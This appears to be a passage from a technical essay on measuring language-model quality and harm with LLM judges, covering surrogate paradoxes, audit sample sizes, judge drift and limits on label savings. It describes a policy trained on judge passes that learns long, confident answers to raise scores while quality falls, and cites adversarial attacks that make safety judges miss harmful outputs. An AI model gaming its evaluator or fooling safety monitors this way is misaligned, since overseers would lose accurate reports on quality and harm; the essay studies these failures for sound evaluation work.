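Training a policy to score well can create new kinds of answer, whereas choosing among existing answers does not. A *surrogate paradox* occurs when a change raises a proxy that correlates positively with the outcome but lowers the outcome. Suppose the team in the running example rewards its policy for passing the judge, and the policy learns to write only long answers.

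| | Half short, half long | All long |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 65% | 80% |
| Estimate from map using the score | 56% | 63% |
| Estimate from map using score and length | 56% | 52% |
| Truly good | 56% | 52% |

Passed answers are good far more often than failed ones, before and after the change. Yet the pass rate rises by 15 points while quality falls by 4. The score correlates with quality because good answers tend to pass, but length also raises the score independently of quality, and training increased the score by making answers longer.

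*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a correlated proxy can mislead. Something else may influence both the proxy and the outcome, or the change being tested may affect the outcome without going through the proxy. Randomising who gets the change does not remove the first problem. So an experiment that randomly assigns prompts to an old and a new policy measures the effect on judge scores correctly, but can still give the wrong sign for the effect on quality.

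Landesberg and Narayan use the familiar reply "You're absolutely right!" to illustrate an answer that scores well on cheap proxies but offers the user little, though they do not measure this. Landesberg's tests use a fixed judge and fixed policies, so they do not measure the effects of training either.

The map with score and length avoids the paradox in the table because the team recorded length and had labels on long answers. Further training may change a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose the policy next learns a confident style of long answer that the judge passes 95% of the time, although only 40% of such answers are good. The map predicts that 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20%, or 58%, are good. An audit of 50 fresh labels would detect this 18-point error about three times in four. Recalibrating then corrects the map for the new style, until another round of training produces a different one.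 A team that keeps optimising therefore needs new target labels after each round, and it should keep those labels out of the training reward.

### Harm too rare for the audit

Suppose experts label 200 random answers and find none of them harmful. If the true rate of harm were 1.5%, the chance of this result would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 1.5%, or up to 150 harmful answers in the pool of 10,000. When none of m labeled answers is harmful, this limit is approximately 3/m. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team needs about 3,000 labels with no harmful cases.

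The usual confidence intervals don't work when every label is "harmless". The labels then have no variance, so the standard formula gives 0% ± 0. The bootstrap gives the same result because every resample also contains only "harmless" labels. The team has to use the binomial calculation above instead.

Using the judge to choose answers for expert review helps only partly, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the answers it did not flag. Suppose a safety judge flags 100 of 10,000 answers, and experts read all 100 and find 20 harmful ones. They also read 200 random unflagged answers and find none. Up to 1.5% of the 9,900 unflagged answers could still be harmful, so the total is between 20 and about 170.

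Knowing the judge's sensitivity would narrow that range. If the judge flags 45 of 50 answers already known to be harmful, its sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. With 20 harmful answers among the flagged ones, the estimated total is then 21 to 25. This estimate assumes that harmful answers in the pool are as easy to catch as the 50 known ones. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers in the pool, the total is about 40.

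### Error rates that move

Research on safety judges gives good reason to doubt that assumption. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) examined four open judges: a fine-tuned Llama 2 from the HarmBench project, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. It measured how often each judge called unsafe answers safe and safe answers unsafe, first on a baseline dataset, then on versions in different styles, and finally after adversarial edits to the answers.

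*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews such work and reports that small changes of style can substantially increase the share of harmful answers that judges miss. It also cites a test of 15 attack techniques in which the optimised attacks could make judges call 100% of harmful outputs safe. That is a worst case, in which someone is actively trying to fool the judge, so it is weak evidence about ordinary changes between model versions. The paper itself studies what happens when the attack, the model or the data changes, and concludes that language-model judges do not reliably measure robustness to attack.

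Even a moderate drop in a judge's sensitivity can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each write 200 harmful answers. If the judge misses 10% of the old model's answers, it flags 180. If the new model's style makes the judge miss 30%, it flags only 140, so the new model appears 22% safer even though it is equally harmful. The team can check for this by measuring sensitivity again on harmful answers that the new model wrote. Fifty such answers are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, but not a fall of a few points.

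A judge's error rates may also change when its provider updates the underlying model, though there is less direct evidence for this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) offers only a prediction that absolute scores would fluctuate more than pairwise comparisons if the judge model changed. Landesberg and Narayan list drift over time as a way calibration can fail, and give recent residuals growing larger than earlier ones as the warning sign. Their main experiment used a single dated version of the judge, so it could not show how often drift occurs or how large it is.

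The team can easily detect a change in the judge by storing its 10,000 answers and running the new judge on them, which requires no oracle labels. If the pass rate moves from 65% to 69% on identical answers, the judge has changed. If the scores on stored answers stay the same but the residuals on new answers grow, the cause is the policy, the prompts or the reviewers. If the provider offers a fixed version of the judge, using it avoids the problem for as long as that version remains available.

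### A judge no better than the model

A judge can be stable and correctly calibrated and still save few labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the saving for pass/fail judges and good/bad labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. With random labels and any number of judge scores, no unbiased estimate can do better than multiply the effective number of labels by

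1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the oracle at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, so a team that would need 1,000 without a judge will still need at least 500 with one.

If a model gets 90% of 1,000 answers right, 100 are wrong. A judge that agrees with the oracle on 90% of those 1,000 answers also makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. How much the judge helps depends on which answers it misjudges.

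| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| It fails 100 good answers and catches every bad one | 0.44 | 44% |
| It fails 50 good answers and passes 50 bad ones | 0.20 | 20% |
| It passes everything | 0 | None |

All three judges have the same agreement rate, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest judges of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat. The gain then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, but stayed below two when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5. The proof does not depend on these models, which are now old.

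The limit of two depends on the theorem's condition. If a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. The saving can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge. The running example also fails the condition, since the judge agrees with the oracle on 72% of answers and only 56% are good. But its saving is only 18%, so a judge that fails the condition is not necessarily useful.

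Several later papers try to get more from weak judges by changing the problem that the theorem describes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, and includes a version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output. These rates are extra information, and they help only if they are accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has weaker models judge debates between stronger ones to make the judge's task easier. If debate raises the judge's correlation with the truth, the limit also rises.

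*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) addresses a ranking problem, finding the top few candidates, with a method that chooses which comparisons to request as it goes. In one test with a budget of 120, a standard approach found 50% of the top candidates. Choosing comparisons more cleverly raised this to only 51%, modelling the judge's bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%. This is a large improvement for a team that wants a shortlist, but it does not reduce the number of labels needed for a level claim.

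### Acting on one verdict

In the running example, the map with score and length gives the correct average, but it assigns every passed answer a more than 50% chance of being good and every failed answer a less than 50% chance. If the team accepts every answer above 50%, it accepts exactly the answers that the judge passed and makes the same 2,800 mistakes as it would without recalibration.

A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In a robustness check, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that for 43% of pairs, the judge's probability of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80%. Two runs on such a pair would disagree at least 32% of the time. Taking the majority of several runs reduces this chance variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

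The map does give a calibrated probability that each kind of answer is good, which the team can weigh against the harm of a mistake. If releasing a bad answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the team should release only answers with more than an 80% chance of being good. Only the short passes, of which 10% are bad, meet that threshold. The long passes can go to experts, who would find 1,600 bad answers among 4,000.

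Reviewing answers this way creates a new selected sample, in which every long pass has an expert label and no other answer does. This can bias the results if the team later uses those labels to evaluate the policy. Dorner and colleagues note that letting a judge abstain when its confidence is low can also bias an evaluation, if the abstentions depend on the evaluated model's performance. The team can avoid both problems by also sending experts a small random share of the answers it would otherwise release or reject automatically, and recording each answer's probability of being labelled.
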